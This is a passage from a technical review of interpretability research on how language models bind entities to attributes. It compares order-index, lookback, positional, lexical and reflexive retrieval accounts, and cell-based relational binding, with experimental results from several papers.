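Box F is at the same token position in both texts, but it is the second distinct box in the first text and the third in the second. A direction along which order increases was still visible when the analysis included only vectors matched in this way. The control does not rule out a direction that encodes repetition, which would look the same because the number of repetitions falls exactly as the order index rises.

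Adding filler phrases of different lengths at the start of the text moves every box to a later position without changing the order of the boxes. The coordinate along the direction had a high correlation with the order index and almost no correlation with the length of the filler. This test separates order from position, though the result is still only a correlation.

**Interjections.** They inserted a long run of words like "ah" after the first pair, so an interjection now held the second box's old position. If moving one step along the direction changed a token position, this edit should now lead the model to an "ah". Instead, the model produced the second attribute, much as before. This is the best of the controls because it tests how the direction affects the answer.

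These results are compatible with position independence. Moving Ann behind Omar did not give her his country, but that test moved finished vectors, so any order index stored in them moved too. A model that retrieves by order index and ignores token position would be expected to produce both results. To give Ann the other country, a researcher has to change the stored index, which the mean intervention may well do.

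### Lookbacks

The circuit and the order direction do not explain how the model gets from a place to a word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories about what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. Each group here has three roles: the character, the container and the drink.

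The basic operation is called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention then compares the pointer with the addresses.

The two copies need not be identical, as long as they produce a high attention score after attention's learned matrices transform them. When they match, attention copies the payload to the later position. Prakash and colleagues call this dereferencing, a programming term for following a pointer to the data it refers to.

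The model answers the question about Carla's cup with two lookbacks:

1. The pointer consists of the order indices of Carla and the cup. It matches the address at "coffee", and the payload is the order index of the drink, "second".
2. The pointer is now "second drink". It matches the address at the same token, and the payload is the word "coffee".

The second lookback looks redundant, since the model could fetch the word straight away. But one of their experiments caught the model between the two. It used pairs of stories like these, with the same question about Carla's cup:

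| | Original story | Counterfactual story |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, tea |
| Second group | Carla, cup, coffee | Bob, bottle, water |
| Right answer | coffee | tea |

Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the original run with the one from the counterfactual run. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a swap after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector must have contained the word by then. A swap between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories but the first drink in the original. If the vector had carried Carla and the cup, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

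Further swaps located the earlier steps. The order indices of the characters and containers are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the drink tokens hold the address and payload in layers 33 to 38. Like switching the tags on both sides, changing the vectors of the characters and containers had little effect when the vectors of later tokens could also change, because the address and the pointer changed together. The answer switched only when the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed, so that the pointer changed but the address did not.

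The LLaMA-7B circuit fits this account fairly well. The Position Transmitters carry a pointer to the object's place in the list into the last token's representation, and the Value Fetchers follow it to retrieve the object. An order index would be convenient for this lookup because "apple" appears before the letter of its box. The model's representation at "apple" therefore can't include that letter, but it can record that the apple is the first object.

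The evidence for lookbacks comes from narrow material. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories from a fixed template, limited to stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. But most of the stories have only two groups, so "first" and "second" could again be tags. The researchers tried three groups only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same mechanism.

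They also tested BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer to the answer appeared in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, but in a different subspace. So the same kind of information can have a different internal form when the texts change. A researcher who reused the directions from the simple stories might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the mechanism was absent.

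A lookback doesn't have to use an order index. When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the researchers infer that the model creates a reference for that relation and looks it up when it reads the question. In layers 24 to 31, swapping only the sentence about seeing or only the question had no effect, but swapping both had an effect, as expected if one holds the address and the other the pointer. The researchers could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves. But since its reference marks who sees whom instead of a place in a list, lookbacks are also compatible with an arbitrary tag.

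### Where the two views still differ

The order-index view keeps most of the tag view. On both views, the model labels the two members of a pair, the label is independent of the words, and a researcher can change it by adding a vector. The order-index view adds that the labels lie in the order of the list. If the tags had no order, there would be no reason for the second to lie between the first and the third, or for an edit that misses its target to produce a neighbouring attribute. The order-index view also better explains the experiments on near and distant tags, since models confuse labels that are close together.

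It is still unclear whether the order index is itself the label that binds a pair. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts to remove any stated relation between the objects and boxes, for example by saying that an apple is visible and that there is a Box E somewhere else. The first object and the first box still had similar coordinates along the order direction, and the correlation across the list was only slightly weaker than in the normal texts. If the index were a label for bound pairs, it should be absent from these texts. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little information about whether a relation exists.

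The model may number everything it reads and use the numbers whenever a question requires them. Or it may derive a separate binding tag from the numbers, which seems closer to what Dai and colleagues mean by calling the order index a "prototype" of the binding ID. They can't tell from their experiments which is right, because they edited only the box in the question and inferred the change in binding from the answer, without observing it in the list.

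A sentence like "Ann and Omar come from Peru and Japan, but not in that order" would be more informative than the static lists used to study the order direction and the LLaMA-7B circuit, where paired items always have matching positions. A model that only matches first with first should get this sentence wrong. If a model got it right, researchers could check whether Ann and Japan had come to share a label. Even for plain lists, the order index can't be the whole explanation, because retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones.

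### The circuit as an answer key

The LLaMA-7B circuit has since become a test for interpretability agents, in which one language model runs experiments on another and explains what its parts do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses, including the LLaMA-7B one. Four of the five people who published that analysis also worked on this study.

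The agent receives the heads of a circuit without their labels. For each head, it can look at what the head attends to, see which words its output favours, and swap its output between texts. It then writes a description of the head. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5, matches each description to one of the published groups, and the agent scores a point if the match is right.

The agent did fairly well across the six tasks, but a closer look weakened the result. In the box circuit, the agent found several heads whose behaviour didn't consistently fit the published description of Value Fetchers. A simpler system that ran no experiments and interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass also found such heads. An agent could lose points on these heads for giving a more accurate description than the one in the answer key.

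The agent's successes are also hard to interpret. Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments. For another circuit in the set, it could recite the heads and their functions from memory. Haklay and colleagues report no such recall for the box circuit, but a good guess is enough to make the test unreliable. The simpler system also scored about as well as the agent, so the score doesn't measure skill at designing experiments.

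As an alternative, they proposed a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A good grouping should therefore put interchangeable heads together. They scored groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to each other than to other groups. For the box circuit, the results were:

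| Grouping | Score |
|---|---|
| Published groups | 0.17 |
| Simpler system, average | −0.09 |
| Agent, average | −0.13 |
| Random groups | −0.24 |

The published groups score highest, which is some independent evidence that the division into four reflects something real in the model. But 0.17 is a low score, which suggests that the heads within a group are less alike than you would expect from their shared name.

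## The view that three retrieval mechanisms work together

Long lists are a problem for the order-index view. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues took two texts with twenty groups each and moved information about a middle position from one into the other, only about 20% of the model's answers came from that position. They concluded that models combine position in the list with two other ways of finding an answer. In the lookback account's terms, the three mechanisms differ in what the pointer at the last token refers to.

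Suppose the fourth clause of a list is "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves:

| Mechanism | What the last token carries | What the model retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place of Tim's group, "fourth" | the food in the fourth group |
| Lexical | the queried word, "Tim" | the food in the group that contains Tim |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "tea" | "tea", if that word occurs in the text |

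Gur-Arieh and colleagues write each mechanism as a causal model with a single variable. Here the variables are P = 4, L = Tim and R = tea. In an ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the language model used.

### Why a model might point to the answer

The lexical mechanism is probably the one most people would expect. The reflexive mechanism exists because tokens can't attend to later tokens. It looks circular, since a model that can point to "tea" would seem to have the answer already.

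For the question "What does Tim love?", the answer "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list, so the vector at "tea" can contain the name. The model can then search from the last token for a food whose vector contains "Tim". The equivalent search fails for the question "Who loves tea?" because the answer "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea".

A reflexive pointer gets around this in three steps:

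1. As the model reads "tea" in the list, it copies a pointer to Tim from Tim's token to the token "tea".
2. As it reads "tea" in the question, attention looks back to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer, which then moves on to the last token.
3. The last token follows the pointer to Tim's token and fetches the name.

The direction of attention rules out a lexical lookup in this case, but the model doesn't have to use a pointer instead. The token "tea" could already hold the answer "Tim" for the model to copy, or the model could rely on the position in the list. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses a pointer.

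### Four people and four foods

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues use pairs of texts like this one, which follows the same logic as their box example:

| Place in list | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
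| Right answer | tea | pie |

After the swap at the last token, a stored place makes the model answer "jam", because Ann is second in the counterfactual text and jam is the second food in the original. A stored "Ann" leads to "ale". A pointer to the answer leads to "pie", which belongs to Pete in the original. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

Arbitrary tags handed out in list order would also produce "jam", so this design can't separate the tag view from the order-index view either.

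The lists in the main experiments have twenty groups, and each of the three mechanisms can point to any of them. This leaves about seventeen groups that no mechanism points to, one of which contains the original answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call an answer from any of the others "mixed".

### How the mix depends on the answer's role

In Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the last token carries the binding information in layers 16 to 18. When this information was swapped, the positional mechanism's influence followed a U-shaped curve across the list. It determined nearly all the answers when the counterfactual question was about the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence, and many answers were mixed. The mixed answers clustered around the place that the positional mechanism predicted and became rarer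 with distance from it. So the positional signal seems to be still present in the middle of the list, but too imprecise to pick out one group.

Which of the other mechanisms helps depends on where the answer stands in its clause. One of the three-role tasks has clauses such as "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", and the question gives two of the words and asks for the third:

| Word asked for | Where the queried words stand | Main mechanism besides the positional one |
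|---|---|---|
| Mary | both after the answer | reflexive |
| pop | one before, one after | both |
| guitar | both before the answer | lexical |

This is good evidence for the account because the direction of attention predicts it. The vector at "guitar" can contain both "Mary" and "pop", while the vector at "Mary" can contain neither "pop" nor "guitar". The pattern held across all ten tasks in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested seven more models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on two tasks and got similar results. Within the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models.

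The mechanisms also affect each other. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional signal gets weaker. When they point to distant groups, neither affects the other. A reflexive pointer to a nearby group suppresses the lexical signal. In interventions that made the positional mechanism agree with the reflexive one (for answers at the start of the clause) or the lexical one (for answers at the end), the model consistently gave the word they agreed on.

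The positional mechanism is weak in the middle of the list, and becomes weaker there as the list gets longer. The general pattern holds when the phrasing varies and when a moderate amount of filler text is added.

### Pointer or finished answer

In the four-person example, "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question, so the vector might already have contained that word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with pairs in which the counterfactual answer does not appear in the original text. In one pair that answer is "cod", which the model should give only if the vector contains the word itself.

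When the researchers made the swap at the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod". When they repeated it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could give a word from outside the text once it had retrieved it. The earlier result therefore can't be explained by models suppressing any word that is missing from the text. The earlier vector must have held something that the model still had to look up.

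They removed the target of the lexical mechanism in the same way, by asking the counterfactual question about a person who doesn't appear in the original text. Without that target, the model fell back on the positional mechanism, and its answers were scattered around the predicted position. This shows fairly directly how retrieval by position alone would behave in a long list.

A second kind of test blocks one token from attending to another. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the answer word in the list, a swap before retrieval no longer produced the answer that the pointer referred to. The same block had no effect on a swap made one layer later, after retrieval. This is again what you would expect if the vector held a pointer before retrieval and a word afterwards.

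Other blocks, in box texts with no swap, traced the route by which the information reaches the last token:

| Blocked attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Last token to the queried word | 37% |
| Last token to the queried word and the token after it | 8% |
| Last token to the token after the queried word only | 97% |
| Last token to the queried word, and the token after it to the queried word | 6% |

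Nearly all the information the last token needs therefore passes through the queried word in the question. Some of it then passes through the next token before reaching the last one, which explains why blocking only the direct route leaves 37%.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms should differ in what information the model must move from the list to the queried word. A lexical lookup can use the queried word, such as "Tim", directly as its key. For a reflexive lookup, the model must first retrieve the pointer from the word's earlier occurrence. When the answer came first in its clause, blocking attention from the queried word to that earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. The block had the largest effect in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came last, blocking attention from the queried word to the answer left accuracy at 86%, and blocking attention from the queried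 word to all the objects and boxes in the list left it at 90%.

Swaps at the words in the list located the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12 and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. This timing also fits, because a mechanism that must collect its pointer before using it would have to start earlier.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each place i in the list a score:

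Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to places i_P, i_L and i_R, respectively. N is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on i_P. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 at i_L and 0 everywhere else, so the lexical term raises the score of that place only. The reflexive term does the same for i_R.

The formula has the following parameters:

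- w_pos is the overall weight of the positional mechanism, a single number for the whole list.
- w_lex and w_ref are the sizes of the lexical and reflexive boosts, with a separate value for each place.
- σ is the spread of the bell curve. It varies with the place according to σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ, which allows the curve to be narrow at both ends of the list and wide in the middle.

With twenty groups, that makes 1 + 20 + 20 + 3 = 44 numbers to learn from the data.

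The spread matters because the area under a Gaussian is fixed, so a wider curve is also a lower one. Its height at the centre is about 0.4/σ. As an invented example, let w_pos be 10, let the lexical boost be 2.5, and leave out the reflexive term. The positional mechanism points to place 10 and the lexical mechanism to place 15. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into probabilities:

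| | Spread 1 | Spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at place 10 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Score at place 9 or 11 | 2.42 | 0.97 |
| Score at place 15 | 2.50 | 2.96 |
| Probability of place 10 | 51% | 5% |
| Probability of place 15 | 11% | 37% |

The positional mechanism has the highest score when the spread is 1, but the lexical mechanism does when the spread is 4, even though neither weight has changed. The lexical mechanism's score also rises slightly, because the wider curve now reaches place 15. The switch happens at a spread of about 1.6, where the peak of the curve falls to 2.5.

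In the second case, more than half the probability goes to places that neither mechanism singles out, so the formula can produce the mixed answers without a fourth mechanism.

The fitted values follow this pattern. For answers in the middle of the clause, the spread was small at the start of the list, grew towards the middle and shrank again near the end. The lexical and reflexive boosts were weakest at the start, flat through the middle and somewhat larger at the end.

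### How well the formula fits

To get data for the fit, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for every combination of the three places. For each combination, they turned the model's scores for the twenty candidate answers into probabilities and averaged them over the swaps, which gave 20³ = 8,000 distributions. They used 70% of these to learn the weights and divided the rest equally between validation and testing.

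They measured the fit with the Jensen–Shannon similarity. For a predicted distribution p, an observed distribution q and their average m, it is

1 − ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) − ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score 0. For Gemma-2-2b on the music task, the scores were:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
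| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with the model's measured positional curve | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with position limited to one place | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
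| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| All probability on the positional place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every place | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the three roles, the full formula scores 0.95, and the version with a sharp positional term scores 0.85. Removing the lexical term barely changes the score when the answer comes first, and neither does removing the reflexive term when the answer comes last. These two results agree with the swaps and the direction of attention.

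Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat putting all the probability on the positional place as the prevailing view. That prediction scores 0.44 on average, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. The comparison is harsher on the positional prediction than it looks, because the score of a prediction that names a single place with certainty depends only on how much probability the language model gives that place. A score of 0.44 corresponds to about 24%. In a list of twenty, a place with 24% could easily be the likeliest answer and still score below a uniform guess. For Qwen2.5-7b on the same task, the two baselines are about equal.

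### What the 0.95 means

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the result as "95% agreement" with the model's next-token distributions. This figure measures how similar the formula's distributions are to the model's, not the percentage of answers that the formula predicts. A uniform guess scores about 0.5, so the useful part of the scale begins around there. The distributions cover only the twenty candidates in the list, so the score excludes any probability that the model gives to other words.

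A bigger limitation is that the formula is fitted to averages, so a close fit can't distinguish a model that combines the mechanisms every time from one that uses different mechanisms for different texts. Suppose the model followed the lexical mechanism with complete confidence in half of the 150 swaps and the positional one in the other half. The average would be an even split between two places, and the formula could fit it closely without describing any single text correctly. The evidence that the mechanisms interact favours a combination, but those measurements are averages too.

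The test data are also close to the training data, with new combinations of places but the same model, task and answer role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the fit for a task about sports and for Qwen2.5-7b on both tasks, and got scores between 0.92 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the formula's general form is right. But they fitted the weights separately in each case, so the results don't show that weights from one task would predict the mix in another.

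The formula only adds the three terms, although the researchers found that the mechanisms strengthen and suppress each other. Leaving out these interactions apparently lowers the score little on average. With the measured positional curve in place of the Gaussian, the formula scores 0.96 to 0.98, still without interactions.

### How a defender of the positional view could reply

A defender of the positional account could start by rejecting the version in which the index is sharp. Dai and colleagues had already found that an edit along the order direction sometimes produces a neighbouring attribute, so a blurred index departs little from their account. On these scores, position is also the largest single component. The blurred positional curve alone scores 0.69, 0.84 and 0.74 for the three roles in Gemma-2-2b, and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7b. In Qwen, the lexical and reflexive terms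 together score only 0.62 to 0.66.

I think this reply defends the existence of the positional mechanism but not the claim that it is sufficient. A blurred index would often lead the model to a group next to the right one, as it did when the lexical and reflexive pointers had no target. But the undisturbed model answered 98% of the box questions correctly in the attention experiments, so something else has to make the choice exact.

 

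The defender could also object that the swap puts the three mechanisms in conflict, which never happens in ordinary text. The swap measures which mechanism determines the answer when they point to different answers, and a mechanism that is overridden there could still contribute most when they all point to the same one. The attention-blocking experiments are useful here because they create no conflict. In the LLaMA-7B circuit, the model computes the place by attending from the queried word to its earlier occurrence. If Gemma-2-2b does the same, blocking attention from the queried word to the list should remove the information about place, but accuracy stayed at 90% when the answer came last. This result is inconclusive, because the place might still have been computed at the last token by another route.

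### Tests by other researchers in 2026

In the largest replication, *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same kind of swap to 22 models from eight families, using lists of twenty groups. They used the ten tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which become 29 when each role that can be the answer is counted separately. All three mechanisms appeared again, but the mix depended on how a model handles position.

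Thirteen of the models use rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer, and in all of them the positional mechanism had the largest share of the three. The other nine are hybrids, which treat position differently in different layers, and in all of them either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4-2B.

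All nine models in the original study belong to the uniform group, so the mix of mechanisms it found does not hold for language models in general. The shares also leave out answers that match no mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these answers cluster around the place the positional mechanism points to, so counting only exact matches probably understates the influence of position.

Model families differ in much besides their treatment of position. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also compared three small models that another group had trained with the same settings. Each has 665 million parameters. One uses rotary embeddings and full attention throughout. Another restricts every second layer to a window of 128 tokens. The last has the same windows but no position information in its full-attention layers. On the box task, the models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens gave these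 results:

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings throughout | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 24.1% |
| With windows | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 31.9% |
| With windows, position only in windowed layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 20.0% |

Windows alone did not reduce the positional share, but removing position information from the full-attention layers nearly halved it. The reflexive share is tiny in every model, as the account predicts for a task where the answer comes last.

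Enouen and Galhotra propose that the model learns to rely less on a group's place in the list because it represents places less well. A probe read the place from the answer's token with 94.8% accuracy in the first model in the table and 82.7% in the last, while its accuracy for the paired object stayed at about 99%. Their explanation is plausible, but the probe shows only that the place is harder to read.

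They also tested the prediction that a model that searches by word should have more trouble when several keys resemble each other. They gave the models four keys, each made of four words, and asked for the value of one. When the keys had no words in common, the model with rotary embeddings throughout led the model with position only in windowed layers by 8.8 points. The lead was 27.2 points with two shared words and narrowed to 18.2 points with three, as both models got worse.

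*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the positional and lexical mechanisms inside attention. It isolates the positional signal by comparing how queries and keys vary together when a box's position matches the queried object's and when it doesn't. It isolates the lexical signal by changing which object the question names. This gives separate subspaces for position and word, and queries and keys align in the positional subspace. The result supports treating the two as distinct signals, but it provides no evidence about the reflexive pointer.

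*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) provides less favourable evidence, from ordinary mistakes instead of swaps. Its texts list pairs of entities and tasks, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question. In seven models, an entity's place in the list helped to predict whether the model would answer wrongly, with scores from 0.593 to 0.843, where guessing gives 0.5. But the place did not predict which wrong answer the model would give. The models chose answers from pairs next to the correct one no more often than chance, whereas a blurred positional signal should make those answers more likely.

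Accuracy was also highest at the start of the list and did not recover at the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest that the filler before the question may be responsible, and they caution that the two settings are not directly comparable. They also tested only the positional part of the account. Still, their results give some reason to doubt that a model's ordinary mistakes cluster around the positional place, as they did in runs where researchers had replaced the last token's vector.

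## Several attributes per entity and relations with more than two roles

"Tim loves tea" gives one person one attribute. An entity can also have several attributes, as in "Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin". That sentence states two facts with two roles each, and either could be true without the other. A single fact can also have three roles, as in "Ann ordered tea in Rome", which says who ordered what and where. Splitting this fact into "Ann ordered tea" and "Ann ordered something in Rome" loses information, because both would also be true if Ann had ordered tea in Oslo and ale in Rome.

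A model has to work out which of Jose's attributes the question asks for, whereas for Ann it may have to combine two words from the question to find the right clause. There is a detailed account of how models handle several attributes, but much less evidence about combining words, because the three-role texts in the mechanism studies don't require it.

### Why one tag is not enough

Take a text in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, words that belong together have the same tag, so Jose, Austin and Berlin would all have tag 2. If the question is where Jose lives, looking up his tag rules out Phoenix and Perm but leaves both Austin and Berlin, because the tag doesn't encode how each city is related to him.

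Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using texts that give each of two people a country, an occupation and a food. They read the facts out of the model by matching each attribute word to the name with the most similar tag, then inferring the relation from the kind of word. For example, if "nurse" matches Greg, it must be his job. A language model could use the same shortcut, but the shortcut fails for Austin and Berlin because both are cities.

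Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that each attribute carries two indices, one for its entity and one for its relation. Both follow the order in which the text introduces them. Their 2024 account had only one index, for a place in the list. With two, the attributes form a grid:

| | Relation 1: birthplace | Relation 2: home |
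|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Each combination of indices is a cell. To find where Jose lives, the model would look for the attribute in cell [2, 2].

### Finding the grid

The main texts describe three entities with four attributes each. All twelve attributes in a text are of the same kind (cities, countries, jobs, objects or people, depending on the domain), so the kind of word doesn't indicate the relation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote each set of facts as a short story, giving 1,000 stories for each of the five domains. The word lists are still small, and a story about jobs uses 12 of only 16 available.

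Dai and colleagues ran Llama3-8B-Instruct on the stories and saved the vector at each attribute. They then used partial least squares regression (PLS) to predict the two indices from the vector's 4,096 numbers. PLS finds the direction along which the vectors and the indices vary together most strongly, then adds further directions, one at a time, that capture more of the relationship. Each direction is called a component. Unlike the principal component analysis in the 2024 study, PLS uses the indices to choose the directions.

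Prediction accuracy levelled off at about two to five components, where it was nearly perfect. As a control, the researchers also predicted randomly assigned indices. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20 of the model's 32, and peaked at or near layer 15. When the researchers plotted the layer-15 vectors along the first two components, the attributes formed a grid, with entities separated in one direction and relations in the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

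The grid shows that the model's vectors distinguish the cells. It is weaker evidence that the model itself arranges the cells in order, because PLS is given the indices and finds directions that fit them. Suppose the vectors for the first, second and third entities formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle. One direction across the triangle would put the corners in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 2, 1, 3, so PLS would find whichever order the indices specified.

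The researchers also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 5, 30, 100, and PLS could still predict them. They take this as a sign that the model encodes order rather than exact numbers, but the triangle would pass that test too. A numbering that goes up and down would have been a useful comparison.

### Changing the indices

To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers needed a question that it couldn't answer by matching phrases. If the question ends "Jose is now living in", the model can find almost the same words in the story and copy what comes next. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. They therefore used a one-shot query, which gives one example of the relation and asks for another: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to". The answer is Berlin, because Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin.

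They propose that the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token and looks for the attribute in that cell. The steering experiments change one index at a time. If W is the matrix that projects a vector onto the components, the average step from index j to the next is

s = average of (Wh_{j+1} − Wh_j)

and the edited vector is

h* = h + αWᵀs

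Here h is the original vector, h_j and h_{j+1} are vectors with the two indices, Wᵀ turns the step back into a full vector, and α sets the size of the edit. In the story about Sean and Jose, the edits should have these effects:

| Query | Right answer | Edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to | Austin | "Phoenix" from relation 1 to 2 | Berlin |
| like Jose to Berlin, Sean to | Perm | "Sean" from entity 1 to 2 | Berlin |

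In all five domains and both models, the edits lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Editing either index at the last token had the same effect. These results are the best evidence for the account, because the account predicts which other attribute should gain. However, the researchers searched for a suitable α between 0.4 and 1.6, and they report changes in logits rather than in answers.

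Two further experiments disturb the grid without trying to produce a particular answer. In one, the researchers moved an attribute's vector towards each of 10,000 points in the plane and recorded that attribute's logit. Each attribute's logit was highest near its own cell. This result is less informative than steering, because moving a vector towards its own cell hardly changes it, so you would expect the highest logit there even if edits in the plane only did damage.

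The other experiment compares the grid's directions with random ones:

- grid: h* = h + αWᵀWh
- random: h* = h + αW_randᵀWh

The edit along the grid stretches the attribute's coordinates, while the random edit adds the same amounts in unrelated directions. Accuracy fell significantly with stronger edits along the grid, but random edits had little or no effect. The comparison is fair only if the random matrix produces edits of similar length, and even then random directions are a weak control.

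A test of single attention heads used a better-designed comparison. The counterfactual story switches each person's birthplace and home but keeps the query the same. "Perm" is now Sean's birthplace, so the answer is Jose's birthplace, which is now Berlin. Berlin is the right answer in both stories, but it has moved from cell [2, 2] to cell [2, 1], so any effect of swapping a head's output should come from the cell rather than the word. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had large effects, and disabling them reduced accuracy much more than disabling random heads.

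The one-shot query doesn't name the relation, so the model has to take it from the example. An ordinary question like "Where does Jose live?" contains the word "live", which the model could compare directly with the wording of the story. The experiments therefore show that a model can use a relation index when the question supplies one through an example, but they don't show that it normally uses one.

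### Changing the structure of the story

Most of the robustness tests report R², the share of the variation in the indices that the prediction explains. For a full grid of three entities and four relations, it translates into typical errors as follows, if both indices have the same R²:

| R² | Typical error in entity index | Typical error in relation index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

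Neighbouring indices are 1 apart. At 0.95, rounding nearly always gives the right cell, while at 0.80 it would often give a neighbouring relation.

The main stories fill every cell in order, so a probe could simply count attributes. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues wrote stories in 13 patterns with different cells missing. In one pattern, the six attributes appear in this order:

| | Relation 1 | Relation 2 | Relation 3 | Relation 4 |
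|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 | 1st | 2nd | | |
| Entity 2 | 3rd | | 4th | |
| Entity 3 | | 5th | | 6th |

R² was about 0.95 for all 13 patterns. But every story in a pattern has the same layout, so a probe trained on that pattern could learn that the fourth attribute always belongs in cell [2, 3]. Testing the probe on a different pattern is stricter, because the fourth attribute may belong in another cell there. Probes generally transferred between patterns, except between the three simplest and the more complex ones. In the simplest patterns each relation occurs only once, so the relation index identifies the attribute without the entity index. A probe from the most complex pattern did well on these patterns when it had to predict only the relation.

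In another test, the researchers kept the first entity's description unchanged and either deleted or reordered attributes of the other two. Probes transferred between the original and altered stories with an R² of about 0.8, using 15 components rather than the two to five of the main experiments. Steering still changed the logits as expected, which matters more than the exact R². The grid also persisted when the story alternated between entities, giving one to three attributes of each before returning to the first.

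The researchers conclude that the relation index encodes when the text first introduced a relation, since it doesn't follow the later order. But the index could instead reflect the relation's meaning, because each relation always has the same index in their templates: birthplace is 1, home is 2, a city the person loves is 3 and one the person dislikes is 4. A probe that detected the meaning of each relation would therefore predict the index perfectly without any information about order. It would also pass the deletion and shuffling tests, because a relation means the same thing wherever it appears.

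Another of their experiments suggests that meaning plays at least some part. They wrote stories in which some relations are similar, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, or hating to be a guard and disliking being a student. They varied whether the similar relations were the first two and the last two, the first three, or the last three. Each time, attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates in the grid. If the coordinates reflected only a count, the pattern would have been the same in all three cases. Meaning can't explain the entity index in this way, because the names vary from story to story and a name like "Jose" doesn't indicate a position.

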